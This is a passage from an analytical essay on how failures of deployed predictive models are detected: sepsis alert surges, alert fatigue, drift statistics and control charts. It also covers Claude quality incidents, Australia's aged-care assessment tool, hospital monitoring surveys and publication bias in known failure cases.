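| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Over the six weeks between the first two rows, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Losing them can raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the remaining patients. The additional 410 alerts a day must have had another cause, most likely the COVID-19 patients.

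The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether it had fallen. More than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in American hospitals during the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were getting worse. But even a correct alert can disrupt an overstretched ward, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. Pausing the alerts was therefore reasonable whether or not their positive predictive value had fallen.

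### Extra alerts and missed cases

On a full ward of 30 patients, the change from 9% to 21% would mean about 43 alerts a week instead of 20. Nurses would notice that without keeping count. But when the model misses a case of sepsis, no alert appears. The nurse sees the patient getting worse and calls a doctor. She would have to look up the patient's score to know that the model had missed the case, and she would have to do this for many patients and remember the results to know that the model's performance had declined.

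Some failures make the users' work easier. If a fault at the invented hospital stopped half of the model's alerts at random, nurses who used to get 200 alerts per 1,000 patients, 120 of them correct, would get 100, 60 of them correct. The number of deteriorating patients without an alert would rise from 80 to 140, but staff might well take the change for an improvement, because the positive predictive value would still be 60% and nurses would have half as many alerts to answer.

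A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore hear about excess alerts much sooner than about missed cases. In Michigan, nurses reported the surge in alerts within a month, but only the validation study showed how many cases the model missed.

### How many alerts a nurse would have to follow

False alerts do at least reach the users, so a nurse could in principle notice that more of them are wrong than before. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's sepsis alerts used to be correct and that the share falls to 12%, about what the validation study measured in Michigan. The nurse wants at most a 5% risk of reporting a decline when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of recognising the decline if it is real. The number of alerts she has to follow up is approximately

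$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80} + 0.842\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88}}{0.20 - 0.12}\right)^2 \approx 136$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Of 136 alerts, about 27 would be correct at the old rate and 16 at the new one. She should report a decline if she counts 19 or fewer.

If she sees five alerts a week, this takes her 27 weeks. Her impressions along the way would be of little use, because a third of her weeks would pass without a correct alert at the old rate, and just over half would at the new rate. Even if the rate fell from 20% to 5%, she would need about 32 alerts, or more than six weeks, to establish the drop by the same standard.

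The 24 hospitals together produced about 900 alerts a day before the pandemic. A group of that size would collect 136 alerts in less than four hours, though it would then have to wait to learn which of those patients had sepsis. Pooling also helps on a single ward, where no one nurse sees enough alerts to detect the decline. Thirty nurses who each see five different alerts a week see 150 between them, so a shared list of alerts and outcomes could reveal the decline after about a week's alerts.

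The calculation also assumes that the nurse finds out what happened to every patient, including those who move to another ward, and that she already knew the old rate. In practice she would need longer than 27 weeks.

### Complacency and fatigue

Users also have to keep checking the model's outputs. One well-known habit that works against this is automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully once it has seemed reliable for a while. It leaves users poorly prepared when the model starts to fail.

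Automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output over their own judgement, is a closely related problem. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested it helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that radiologists performed worse with it. A radiologist who looks mainly where the software has placed a mark is unlikely to discover what it has missed. Dutch probation officers were in a similar position because they saw OxRec's result just before entering their own conclusion.

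When a model is often wrong or interrupts too often, staff can develop alert fatigue and begin to ignore all its alerts. In the opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model itself. The figure may understate how many alerts staff acted on, since a nurse may read an alert and see to the patient without clicking to acknowledge it. But if the nurse in the calculation followed up only 13% of her five weekly alerts, she would need four years instead of 27 weeks.

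Mirugwe uses the term "silent override" for clinicians learning to ignore a model's recommendations. In a sense these clinicians have noticed that the model is unreliable, and they have protected their own patients from some of its errors. But they have no reason to report problems with recommendations they no longer read, so the people in charge of the model may never learn of the problem. Ignoring the alerts also makes a further decline harder to notice, because a nurse who expects nearly every alert to be false won't be surprised by another false one.

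### Changes that clinicians see first

The best argument for relying on users is that they can often see the cause of a failure before anyone can measure its effect. For almost every kind of drift, Finlayson and colleagues, who include Karandeep Singh of the Michigan studies, list signs that frontline clinicians should report. Clinicians can notice many of these signs without counting correct and false alerts.

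One of their examples is troponin, a protein that doctors measure in the blood to diagnose heart attacks. A positive result on the older tests almost always meant a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests can also be positive in various other conditions. A model trained on results from the older tests may make errors from the day the laboratory switches. The doctors who order the test know about the switch and can report it that day, whereas the errors would take weeks or months to show up in outcome data.

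Hospitals introduce order sets, which let a doctor request a standard group of tests at once. Many models treat a doctor's order for a certain test as a sign that the patient may be seriously ill, so their scores can rise when the test becomes routine. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to the prediction than the result. The hospital's IT department might regard a new order set or note template as a minor convenience, while the staff who use it know that it has changed what goes into the record. Clinicians may also be the first to see that a celebrity's cancer diagnosis is bringing in people with few or no symptoms.

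A single report of this kind is enough to start a review, so the sample-size problem doesn't arise. Such reports also work for changes that cause missed cases, which users would otherwise be unlikely to notice.

However, clinicians can report only changes they know might matter, and models can depend on things nobody would suspect. A model for detecting hip fractures relied heavily on the brand and model of the X-ray scanner. A melanoma-detection model was tested on the same skin lesions before and after someone had marked them with a surgical pen, and the share of harmless lesions it classed correctly (its specificity) differed by up to 40%. A dermatologist who has always marked lesions before photographing them would see nothing unusual to report.

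Knowing that a hospital has changed something doesn't show whether the change affected a model. Hospitals change their tests, software and routines all the time, and most of these changes probably do little harm to any given model. A committee that received a report of every change could soon develop alert fatigue. Some drift, such as the gradual spread of statins in England, also has no starting date to report.

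Clinicians usually can't do some of the other things on the list. Finlayson and colleagues want them to report models that have begun to overestimate or underestimate risk systematically, the judgement that took the nurse 27 weeks. The researchers don't expect clinicians to do this alone, since their proposed review committee would also monitor accuracy. Users would then mainly help by telling the committee when and where to look.

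### Complaints about a language model

Users are more likely to notice failures when they can judge an output as soon as they get it. Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, differs from the predictive models discussed here in that it writes text and computer code. A programmer can often tell within minutes whether its code works, while a nurse may wait days to learn whether a predictive model's alert was right. Claude also has many users, who compare their experiences online.

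Between early August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude, rather than drift, made some of its answers worse. The Decoder reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, that some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and that the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and the company identified them only after many reports from users. Anthropic's own account says that its evaluations did not capture the decline users described. One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the finished answer can miss them.

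Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did, but their first reports were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", according to a passage of Anthropic's account quoted in FeedBagel's *Anthropic Postmortem*. A service with so many users always has some who think it has got worse, so only an increase in complaints is evidence of a fault, and the increase became clear only in late August. The faults also affected different users in different ways, and one was so erratic that the same request could fail once and succeed the next time. On 12 September, more than a month after the trouble began, Anthropic reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put remedies in place.

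The users could not have found the causes themselves. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load", in a passage from its account that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. Outsiders could not check this, because worse answers look the same whether they come from a bug or from a decision to save money.

Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to the product in March and April. Each affected a different group of users on its own schedule, so the symptoms varied widely between users. Willison (2026), in a note on the company's account, explains that one change was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away.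 A bug repeated the deletion at every later step of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the company had fixed all three problems by 20 April and that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, was not affected.

A fault like this can escape tests of the model, because the model has not changed. The users were testing the whole product, in long working sessions with interruptions. This took up their own time, and some lost patience. Fortune (2026) reports that several cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

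In both episodes the complaints turned out to be justified, but that is weak evidence about complaints in general, because a company that investigates complaints usually publishes a long technical account only if it finds a fault.

### Users who cannot act on what they notice

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool shows what can happen when users have no authority to correct a result. Assessors interview older people who need care and enter the answers into the tool, which then assigns each person a level of funding. For help at home through the Support at Home programme, a separate algorithm also sets the person's priority. The Australian National Audit Office describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it did not learn from past records, and there is no evidence that it has drifted. But the assessors, like the nurses in Michigan, meet the people whom the results affect.

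In the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to stop assessors from overriding the tool, according to testimony reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was if they could not override the tool and it did not use their written observations, and was told that they were there to run it.

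The Senate ordered a wider inquiry into the programme in November 2025. The terms of reference in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* covered matters such as prices, co-payments and access to services, but did not name the tool. Complaints drew attention to the tool. Headlines collected in Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show how the dispute grew. In March the minister insisted that complaints were minimal. By late April hundreds of older people had reported being moved to a lower level of care, assessors were saying that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened an investigation.

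In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The law does not let assessors replace a result even when they consider it clinically inappropriate, and the Ombudsman recommended changing this.

The government has a serious argument for standard rules. Money for aged care is limited, and the department sees the rules as a way to share it consistently. If assessors could change results freely, two people with the same needs might get different funding because one assessor was more generous or one family more insistent. Aged care minister Sam Rae told Aged Care Insite (2026) that the new system was producing faster and fairer outcomes and that assessors had completed about 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026.

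This argument for banning overrides doesn't account for the information the department loses. Each override would record when a trained person disagreed with the tool, and a sudden rise in overrides for one group of people would be a reason to investigate. Without overrides, the department has to rely on complaints from older people and their families, who know their own result but can rarely compare it with anyone else's. Assessors could supply the same information without changing any result if the software let them record that they disagreed and why.

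Such records would still count only disagreements with the tool, which are not necessarily errors. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. On 6 October the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. It is not yet clear whether outside experts can use this information to reproduce the results.

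Political pressure has produced a partial remedy. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed an opposition bill for human oversight of the tool's decisions, although the governing Labor Party voted against it, and that Rae then promised a government solution. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due in the first half of that year.

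## What operators' own monitoring can and cannot detect

Australia's assessors could see a doubtful result but had no power to change it. An operator can change its model or switch it off, and it can store every prediction, so it ought to be well placed to notice a silent failure. It can monitor the model's inputs, its predictions, and the outcomes that later show whether those predictions were right. Tests on inputs and predictions give results within days, but they detect changes, which may be harmless. Comparing predictions with outcomes measures accuracy directly, but outcomes can take years to arrive, and the operator never learns some of them.

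### Tests on inputs

Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. The operator divides an input into bins, such as age bands, and compares each bin's current share of cases with its share in a reference period:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (\text{new}_i - \text{old}_i)\,\ln\frac{\text{new}_i}{\text{old}_i}$$

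A bin adds nothing if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has, because the difference and the logarithm then have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large one.

Suppose that the invented hospital's model uses a single input, whether the patient is breathing fast. Fast breathers get a score of 60% and set off an alert, and everyone else gets 10%. In the first month 20% of patients breathe fast. Then a neighbouring hospital closes and sends over its sickest patients, and the share rises to 45%:

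$$(0.45 - 0.20)\ln\frac{0.45}{0.20} + (0.55 - 0.80)\ln\frac{0.55}{0.80} = 0.203 + 0.094 \approx 0.30$$

The index is well above 0.25, although the model works as well as before. Of every 1,000 patients, 450 have the high score, and 270 of those (60%) deteriorate. Of the other 550, 55 (10%) deteriorate. AUC rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78.

After the new treatment halves the risk of high-score patients, the index is zero because 20% of patients still breathe fast, but the positive predictive value has fallen to 30%.

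Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. For example, 20% of patients might breathe fast, 20% might have a fever and 10% might have both. If the two conditions later always occur together, twice as many patients have both, but the index for each input is still zero.

The index rises by chance in small samples. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, the expected index is about the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bins and 100 new patients, the expected index is 0.09, and it would exceed 0.1 in about a third of such samples. With 1,000 patients, the expected index is 0.009.

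### Control charts

Factories have used control charts for about a century to separate real changes from ordinary variation. The operator plots a figure for each week or month, with limits three standard deviations above and below its usual value. For a share p among n cases, the limits are

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The invented hospital usually has 20% of its 1,000 monthly patients on alert, so the limits are 16.2% and 23.8%. It can also chart the positive predictive value, which is usually 60%, with a lower limit that depends on the number of alerts. For the three kinds of drift the hospital went through at the start, the results are:

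| | PSI | Share of patients on alert | Positive predictive value | Lower limit for that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | 0.08 | 10% (alarm) | 60% (no alarm) | 45% |
| Outcome becomes rarer | 0.02 | 15% (alarm) | 40% (alarm) | 48% |
| Relation changes | 0 | 20% (no alarm) | 30% (alarm) | 50% |

The chart of alerts raises a needless alarm when the inputs change, and it misses changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The chart of the positive predictive value is correct in both cases, but the hospital needs outcome data to draw it.

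Even that chart is slow to show a small decline. If the positive predictive value slipped from 60% to 55%, the monthly figure would fall below the limit in only about one month in fifteen. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up each month's deviation from the usual value, would show a run of small shortfalls sooner.

### One test on the predictions

Even when nothing has changed, about one point in 370 falls outside the chart's limits. This hardly matters for a single monthly chart, but a hospital that kept a daily chart for each of a model's 91 inputs would get a false alarm about every four days.

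Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, built a model that estimates whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within two weeks. Using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area, they trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use up to August 2020. They ran one test on the model's predictions instead of testing each of its 91 inputs. The test did not need patients' outcomes. It compared the distribution of predicted risks in two groups of patients, such as those from before and after a change, and raised an alarm if the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

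At one hospital, the detector picked up changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). These changes made the model's predictions worse, and AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The researchers could measure this drop because they were using old records that showed which patients had died. A hospital running the detector live would have received the alarm without knowing whether the predictions had got worse.

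Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, the sort of change that Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to report. The detector raised no alarm. The switch may not have harmed this model, which had 90 other inputs. But the lack of an alarm is weak evidence of that, because a test on predictions would also miss a switch that changed which patients died without changing the spread of predicted risks.

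The result also depends on the period compared. The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one block, but they found one in April 2020 when they tested a 14-day window that moved forward day by day.

Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or not at all. Retraining required outcomes, so the method speeds up detection, but repair still has to wait for those outcomes. That the method helped is more believable than the reported size of the benefit, an AUC gain of 0.44 over the model that was never updated. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, that gain implies the never-updated model had an AUC of at most 0.56, far lower than the other results suggest. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the gain, which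 tends to inflate the result.

### A stable AUC and more false alarms

Operators that do have outcomes can still miss a problem by choosing the wrong measure. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years. Most of the team worked for Dedalus, a health software company. Hospital M is a community hospital, and hospital H specialises in heart disease and diabetes. AUC did not change significantly for any of the six models, at either hospital. At hospital H the alert rates were steady as well, but at hospital M they rose for all three conditions. The figures for sepsis at hospital M were:

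| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

Between 2018 and 2021, the model's alerts rose from 119 to 172 per 1,000 patients, while sepsis cases stayed at about 17 per 1,000. Even if the model had flagged every case, its positive predictive value would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think the likely cause was longer patient records, which gave the model more observations to react to.

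In this case, a simple count of alerts would have been more useful than AUC. The hospital averaged about 14,600 cases a year. At that volume, a control chart based on 2018 would have put the upper limit for the alert rate at 12.7%, and the rate passed that limit in 2019.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the extra alerts did not make the models less useful. They base this on net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from correct alerts after multiplying the false alarms by t/(1 − t), where t is the risk at which the model sends an alert. For sepsis at hospital M, t was about 2.7%, so one false alarm counts as 1/36 of a correct alert, and 53 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients count the same as missing one or two more cases of sepsis. That may be acceptable for catching a deadly illness, but the formula leaves out alert fatigue, which can lead staff to ignore some of the correct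 alerts too.

### Late, altered and missing outcomes

Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) say in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* that tracking a model's accuracy over time is hard in practice, because somebody has to keep labelling new cases. They consider testing the model's inputs more feasible. An operator with enough staff and money can keep labelling cases, but some outcomes can't be obtained however much the operator spends.

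An operator of a breast screening model may have to wait three years to learn how many cancers it misses. British women in the screening programme have a mammogram every three years, and a cancer that everyone overlooks may not be found until the next one. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, therefore followed 115,973 women for 39 months to test a Google model. Doctors found 876 of the 2,001 cancers at the original screening, and the other 1,125 were found later. The model had flagged 91% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 54% of all of them. An operator that scored the model after a few months would get a figure near 91%, because most of the cancers the model missed would not yet have been found.

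When nurses act on alerts, an accurate model can produce the same records as one that has drifted. If the nurses' response halves the risk for the 200 patients on alert in the invented hospital, from 60% to 30%, the positive predictive value is 30%, the same as when the new treatment had made the scores wrong.

The hospital could tell the two situations apart by withholding a random tenth of its alerts, or 20 a month. About 12 of those patients will deteriorate if the scores are right, and about 6 if the scores have become twice too high. Withholding 16 alerts is enough by the same standard that required a nurse to follow 136. But if the model works, about 6 patients a month will deteriorate whom the nurses would have protected, and few hospitals would accept that.

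Retraining on such records can do further damage. The new model would estimate a 30% risk for patients who breathe fast. If the hospital sent alerts only above, say, 50%, alerts for these patients would stop, nurses would no longer step in, and the risk would go back up to 60%. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the dangers of continual retraining.

Sometimes an operator sees outcomes only for the cases its model selects. For example, a hospital might give a blood test for a hidden illness only to the 200 patients per 1,000 with a high score. If 120 of them have the illness, and so do 80 of the 800 untested patients, the model finds 60% of cases but appears in the records to find all of them. If the illness then becomes twice as common among low-score patients, the model finds only 43% of cases, and the records don't change. The hospital could detect the problem by testing a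 random 100 low-score patients, since about 20 of them would be ill instead of 10. Zillow had a similar gap in its data because it rarely learned what a house was worth when the owner had turned down its offer.

### Two failures that monitoring caught

Despite these obstacles, operators sometimes find a failure before anyone else reports it. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check showed the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, lead author of a 2022 study of the decline, told the outlet that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

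The doctors could hardly have reported the failure, because a missing prompt, like a missing sepsis alert, gives users nothing to notice. Even the check detected it only after many patients had missed a conversation that might have spared them pointless chemotherapy.

Monitoring found the other failure before it could affect anyone's care. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues, who include staff from Google and from British hospitals, ran Google's mammography model silently at 12 screening sites in London. They had chosen the alert threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks they reviewed the first figures:

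| | Model, first period | Human first reader, first period | Model, after new threshold | Human first reader, after new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The percentages are recall rates, the share of women whom the model or the reader would call back for more tests. In the earlier study, the model's recall rate was 6.5%. A control chart centred on that figure would have raised an alarm at service 1 after about 300 women.

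The team could not have found this so quickly from outcomes. At the London study's cancer rate, screening would have detected cancer in only about 29 of the 3,678 women in the first period. AUC would not have revealed the problem either, since it was 0.98 in both the old and new data. The model still ranked the images well, but its scores had shifted upwards relative to the threshold. One possible reason is new equipment. In the earlier study, the model recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer type of Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for the older type.

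The new threshold only partly solved the problem, as service 2's rate was still 10%. Both the model's and the human readers' results also varied a lot from week to week, which Kelly and colleagues see as a serious difficulty for monitoring accuracy after launch. The team was also running a study and had people assigned to look at the numbers, which ordinary operators may not have.

### How many hospitals check

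The best figures on ordinary practice come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals about their software. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 survey in Health Affairs. According to Healthcare Dive's report on their analysis, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias.

The latest published results on testing are from 2024. ONC, the US government's office for health IT, counted 1,587 hospitals that used predictive models within their record systems. Of these, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 58% had checked all or most of them after launch. The figures rise to 82% and 79% if hospitals that had done so for only a few models are included. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine,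 2025) uses the same survey but also counts hospitals whose models run outside the record system. Its figures are lower, at 66% for accuracy and 53% for checks after launch. About a third of the hospitals neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after launch.

The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The association asked about testing again in its 2025 survey, but the first major analysis of that survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), covers only which tools hospitals use and who built them.

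These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would catch a silent failure. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has one item for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". A hospital can truthfully tick it after a single check in the first month, or for tracking whether a tool saves time. The item does not cover how often a hospital checks or whether its checks use outcomes. Hospitals also report on themselves, and only about half of them responded in 2024. Of those that did, 18% did not know whether anyone monitored their models after launch.

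### The cost of checking, and who should do it

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. At that rate, a hospital with 20 models would need 1,150 hours, roughly two thirds of one employee's year. The long duration may be a bigger problem than the labour, because a model can fail and do a lot of harm in eight months. The Stanford audit took only about three hours of work a week, so much of the time presumably went on waiting for data or for other people.

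Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe any American health system could validate a model in its own clinical use. That seems too pessimistic, given what Michigan and Pennsylvania did, but both are large university systems. ONC found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models. They could still chart alert counts, which requires only the software's own log. Such a chart would have shown the rise at hospital M, but it would have shown Pennsylvania's missing prompts only if the number of prompts had changed noticeably.

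Besides cost, models can go unchecked because the vendor and the hospital each leave the job to the other. A vendor can see that its software is running but usually lacks the patients' outcomes, while the hospital has the outcomes but may assume that the vendor has already tested the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models they had built themselves than those that came with their record system. Models from record-system vendors are the most common kind, and 80% of the hospitals in ONC's analysis used them in 2024. Epic responded to the Michigan study by pointing out that hospitals need to tune its sepsis model before using it. According to Huang, Lyu and colleagues, nearly 17% of hospitals did not know who had built their models in 2024, up from 1% a year earlier. An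 increase that large may partly reflect a change in who filled in the form.

Responsibility is also often unclear inside the hospital. ONC found that 74% of hospitals named more than one person or body as accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. ONC compares this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same financial models. The comparison holds only if each group has a defined task, which the survey did not establish. The survey also did not cover who may switch a model off. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advises buyers to decide this in advance, along with how they will detect failures (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is a nonprofit recruiting hospitals to help it work out how to evaluate AI devices in use.

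Outside pressure on hospitals to monitor their models is growing but still weak. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certificate for responsible use of AI whose standards include monitoring (HIT Consultant, 2026). Certification is voluntary, and the hospitals with the fewest people to monitor a model may be the least likely to apply.

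## Do outsiders notice more often, or only publish more often?

Surveys show how many hospitals say they check their models, but not how many failures the checks find. The evidence on who finds failures comes from individual cases. The table compares nine of these cases, including the 2025 faults in Claude, although Claude is not a predictive model.

| Case | What changed | Who saw the first sign | Who made it public | Compared with | Time taken | Who bore the cost |
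|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, 2009 | Searches during a pandemic | Health officials, perhaps also Google | Google and the CDC, 2011 | Doctors' reports, emergency-room visits | Two years to a full account | Anyone relying on the estimates |
| Google Flu Trends, 2012–13 | News coverage, the search engine, or both | Unknown | Forecasters and reporters, January 2013 | CDC figures | 17 months after estimates began running high | Anyone relying on the estimates |
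| Epic sepsis model, missed cases | Perhaps nothing | Michigan researchers | The same researchers, June 2021 | Patient records | Three years from release | Patients |
| Epic sepsis model, extra alerts | COVID-19 patients arrived | Michigan nurses | Researchers, 2021 | The usual number of alerts | About a month | Nurses |
| OxRec | Nothing (wrong since launch) | Inspectors | The Inspectorate, February 2026 | The published formula | Seven years | Suspects, convicted people, possibly victims |
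| Zillow Offers | Growth in house prices | Zillow | Bloomberg and analysts, then Zillow, autumn 2021 | Sale prices | Four months from the first large error | Zillow, its investors and staff |
| Pennsylvania's cancer model | The pandemic | The health system's routine check | Researchers, 2022 | Recorded deaths | Unknown | Patients |
| Google's mammography model | Perhaps the scanners | The team testing it | The same team, 2026 | Its earlier recall rate | Two weeks | Nobody (a silent test) |
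| Claude, 2025 | Faults in the infrastructure | Users | Users, then Anthropic | Earlier answers | Five weeks | Users |

Someone who knows the most famous of these cases could easily arrive at the following argument:

1. In the known cases, outsiders noticed the failure first.
2. The known cases are typical.
3. The operators could have noticed.

Therefore, nobody can rely on operators' monitoring.

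### Who noticed first

Outsiders published first in four of the nine cases: the flu estimates of 2012–13, OxRec, Zillow and Claude. They clearly noticed first in only two, OxRec and Claude. Zillow had its own sales figures months before Bloomberg reported anything. Google compared Flu Trends with the CDC's figures after every season, but it is not known when its engineers recognised either error, so it is unclear who noticed first in the two flu cases. In the other four cases, the first sign reached somebody on the operator's side.

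The Michigan validation study is easy to miscount. It is entry 123 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives that entry as an example of "public-sector independent research". A count based on such labels would credit outsiders with a discovery made by the hospitals' own university. Even if the Michigan researchers do count as outsiders, outsiders were clearly first in only three of the nine cases.

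The claim that outsiders noticed first is false for these cases, or at least unproven. But in four of the nine, the first sign did not come from the operator's routine checks. Two of these were OxRec and Claude, and in the other two the sign came from people on the operator's side who were not part of its monitoring. Michigan's nurses complained because the alerts disrupted their work, and the validation study grew at least partly out of one researcher's curiosity about vendors. Routine checks clearly came first in only three cases (Zillow, Pennsylvania and London), and the London team was running a research study.

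### How publication distorts the record

Nine cases would be too few for a reliable percentage even if somebody had drawn them at random, and nobody did. A failure becomes a known case only if someone notices it and someone publishes it. Suppose that 1,000 deployed models fail, and that operators and outsiders differ in how many failures they notice and how many they publish:

| | Failures noticed first | Share published | Public cases |
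|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Outsiders | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Nobody | 150 | – | 0 |

The public record contains 48 cases, and outsiders found 40 of them, or 83%. Yet outsiders were first in only 50 of the 850 failures that anyone noticed, or 6%. This is a selection effect, and a simple relation describes its size:

$$\frac{\text{outsiders' public cases}}{\text{operators' public cases}} = \frac{\text{noticed by outsiders}}{\text{noticed by operators}} \times \frac{\text{outsiders' publication rate}}{\text{operators' publication rate}}$$

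In the example, this is 5 = 1/16 × 80. Someone who sees only the public cases knows the 5 but has to guess the other two numbers. If outsiders are 80 times as likely as operators to publish a failure they notice, operators noticed 16 times as many failures. If outsiders are five times as likely to publish, both groups noticed the same number, and if they are only twice as likely, outsiders noticed two and a half times as many.

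Outsiders may also find failures that the operator already knew about. Suppose they find 40 of the 792 that operators kept private, and publish 32. The record then grows to 80 cases, and outsiders appear to have discovered 72 of them, although operators were the first to notice half of the 80.

None of this shows that operators monitor their models well. If there were another 15,000 failures that nobody noticed, the same 48 cases would still be public, but operators would be catching 5% of failures instead of 80%.

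The real publication rates are unknown, but outsiders seem very likely to publish more readily. Researchers and journalists publish for a living, and the Dutch Inspectorate reports its findings as part of its job. An operator that finds and repairs a fault gains little by announcing it and may attract lawsuits. The faults that operators themselves found in Pennsylvania and London are public because people were writing research papers about those models.

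### What studies of corporate fraud found

The closest field in which researchers have tried to measure this is corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who had first prompted the exposure, which was often not the person the press had credited. For Enron, an energy company, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower. They credited the media only when a story did not attribute the information to another source.

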